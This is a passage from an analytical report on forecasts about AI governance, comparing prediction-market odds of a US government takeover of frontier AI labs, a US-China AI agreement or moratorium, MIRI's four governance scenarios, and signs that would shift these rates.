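| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030 | Metaculus, August 2025 | 26% | 0.07 |

CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030* tracks another Manifold question, which stood at 65 per cent in June 2026 with 39 forecasters. The gap between this and Metaculus' 23 per cent is too large for the extra year to explain, and probably reflects differences in wording and in who chooses to answer.

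A takeover would not necessarily shut out people without clearances, so the takeover rates are an upper limit on the odds of a split within the state by this route. But laboratories could also seal off their work without a takeover.

### Forecasts of who builds advanced AI

The most careful forecast, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, concerns a different question. The research group IAPS asked a panel of six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times as fast. Assuming that an American developer builds it by the end of 2035, the panel estimated the chance that the project would be government-led, meaning that the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

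The average answer was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 11 to 61. The policy experts said 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. The most likely form was a government-led group of several laboratories (14 per cent), followed by a single private contractor (9 per cent). Nationalising a company halfway through the work was put at 4 per cent. The participants also thought that if the government led, there was a 46 per cent chance that the project would be controlled by the armed forces or intelligence agencies, which are the most used to compartmentalising secret work.

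The 34 per cent estimates who would build the system, not when, so it cannot be turned into a yearly rate. The organisers also gave participants a list of 35 past American innovations, in which the government had led 23 per cent of the earlier AI breakthroughs but 78 per cent of the very expensive projects. Weighting all five groups of cases equally gave 59 per cent, with a range of 21 to 88. Participants barely changed their estimates after seeing the list and talking to each other, so the 35 cases did little more to settle the question than two would have.

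The workshop provides no evidence on joint programmes. The list leaves out technologies that several countries developed, such as the Human Genome Project. The definition also counts a system as American if Americans make the main decisions, even when other countries help pay for it, so an allied programme led by Washington could count as a national one.

### Forecasts of an agreement with China

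On Metaculus's June 2026 figures, the rate for a government takeover is nearly three times the rate for an agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI. If those were the only two possibilities, the takeover would come first in almost three cases out of four.

The wording of the question also matters. In August 2025 the forecast probability that the two countries would sign a treaty before 2030 was 26 per cent, but the probability that both would be parties to one by 2030 was 16 per cent. Part of the difference may be legal, because a country that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only when it ratifies, and in the United States that requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

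Informal promises are harder to classify. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. Under one Manifold question, nearly identical statements published by the two governments within 24 hours of each other would count if cabinet-level officials or their deputies endorse them. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would not count even under that question, because it did not appear in any written statement.

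A worldwide halt looks no more likely. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance at 23 per cent by the end of 2033, which implies a rate of about 0.03 a year. A moratorium counts only if it has serious enforcement, and voluntary guidelines do not qualify.

None of these questions covers whether Washington will again bar foreigners from an American model, or whether allied countries will build a frontier model together. The closest ones on Metaculus concern chips. In June 2026 its members gave an 8 per cent chance that Nvidia would have a chip factory in China by 2033, and a 5 per cent chance each that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses would buy a Chinese-designed AI chip by 2028. They evidently expect few new ties in hardware, though companies could have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid both moves. The outcome with the most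 evidence behind it in 2026 therefore has the fewest published odds.

### The order that each scenario assumes

Some researchers describe possible futures instead of estimating odds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four, each implying a different order. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction.

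In the "Light-Touch" future, private companies keep developing AI with little interference. None of the three outcomes happens for a while, so this future mostly delays the sequence. MIRI sees no credible way for it to last, because governments will step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies. In the model, the rates start low and rise.

In MIRI's "US National Project" scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and seeks control over its development worldwide. If it puts the laboratories behind security barriers, a split within the state comes first, and a wider split between states follows as Washington tries to keep its lead. MIRI also asks how such a project might bring in foreign developers, which could let allies join later on American terms.

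Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival states slow each other down by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The programmes are already separate, so the split between states comes first. But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. MIRI points out that security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments look in. A thorough split within either state would hide its projects from the other side and upset the balance. An agreement with inspections could follow, particularly if the two sides found a way to share the benefits.

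Only the last future, "Off Switch and Halt", puts a multinational arrangement first. Governments would build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them to stop frontier development, possibly for decades. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a version led by the United States and China, and argues that governments that are not worried about losing control of AI might still support a halt to prevent mass unemployment, misuse or instability between states.

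MIRI rates the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and rates no other future as well. Those ratings measure how good each future would be, not how likely it is. Forecasters consider the halt much less likely than a government takeover. MIRI could reasonably answer that it is trying to change the odds, but that makes its preferred order a proposal rather than a forecast.

In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview from October 2026, Jeremie and Edouard Harris propose a fifth sequence: the splits come first, then an AI disaster with a real death toll, then an agreement. The Harrises run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed arms-control negotiators. They expect Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after the disaster, without a treaty, partly because the Senate would have to ratify one. On this view, the rate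 for an agreement is close to zero in normal times and very high for a few weeks after a catastrophe, so an average of 0.04 a year describes neither period. Jeremie Harris adds that the technology to check China's compliance does not yet exist, so even a frightened government might sign a deal it could not verify.

### Signs to watch

Time without an event is evidence for a lower rate. Someone who treats a rate of 0.5 a year as one event in two years should lower it to one in three, about 0.33, after another year without an event. Specific events should change the rates faster.

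**Between states.** The next test is 17 February 2027, when data-centre operators that already serve Chinese companies will need an American licence. The rate should rise if many are refused, or if a country that has joined both the American and Chinese groups is refused a chip licence. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for tighter export controls on China and stronger action against smuggling. Overriding a presidential veto of a strong bill would still take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The rate should fall if Chinese buyers start to receive large numbers of the chips Washington has approved, or if a court rules that using a hosted model is not an export.

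For splits within a state, the clearest warning would be clearance rules for ordinary research staff. Wiblin thinks Congress could order companies to protect their weights from Chinese theft before they train stronger models, which might unintentionally bring such rules closer. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the president answered "I might" when asked about buying in. His example was Intel, where the government took about 9.9 per cent of the shares but no board seat. A similar deal should hardly change the rate, but a government right to approve executives should raise it a lot.

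A failed share offering would matter too, since *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) already makes the case for a public takeover. So would a wider ban on doing business with a blacklisted laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that Anthropic depends on data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at least two of which have military contracts. If they had to drop Anthropic, it could not stay at the frontier. In China, the sign to look for is an order forbidding a leading developer to publish its weights. The rate should fall if the courts limit the Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers, or if laboratories keep widening access to their strongest models within weeks.

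**Multinational arrangements.** New signatories to Pax Silica or WAICO should barely move the strict rate. It should rise if several countries budget money for a shared frontier model, or if there is a working method of checking where chips are and what they are being used for. A supplier that kept serving an ally during a quarrel because a treaty required it would be better evidence than any summit. The rate should fall if Washington refuses chips for a joint data centre, or if free open-weight models stay so close to the frontier that finance ministers see no reason to pay for a shared one.

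The rate at which both splits happen at once depends on how many foreigners work on frontier models and on how officials write their orders. A secrecy law that tied access to citizenship would raise it. Officials exempted the company's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction only after two weeks. If the next restriction exempts foreign staff from the start, this rate should fall, and the rate of splits between states alone should rise by about the same amount.
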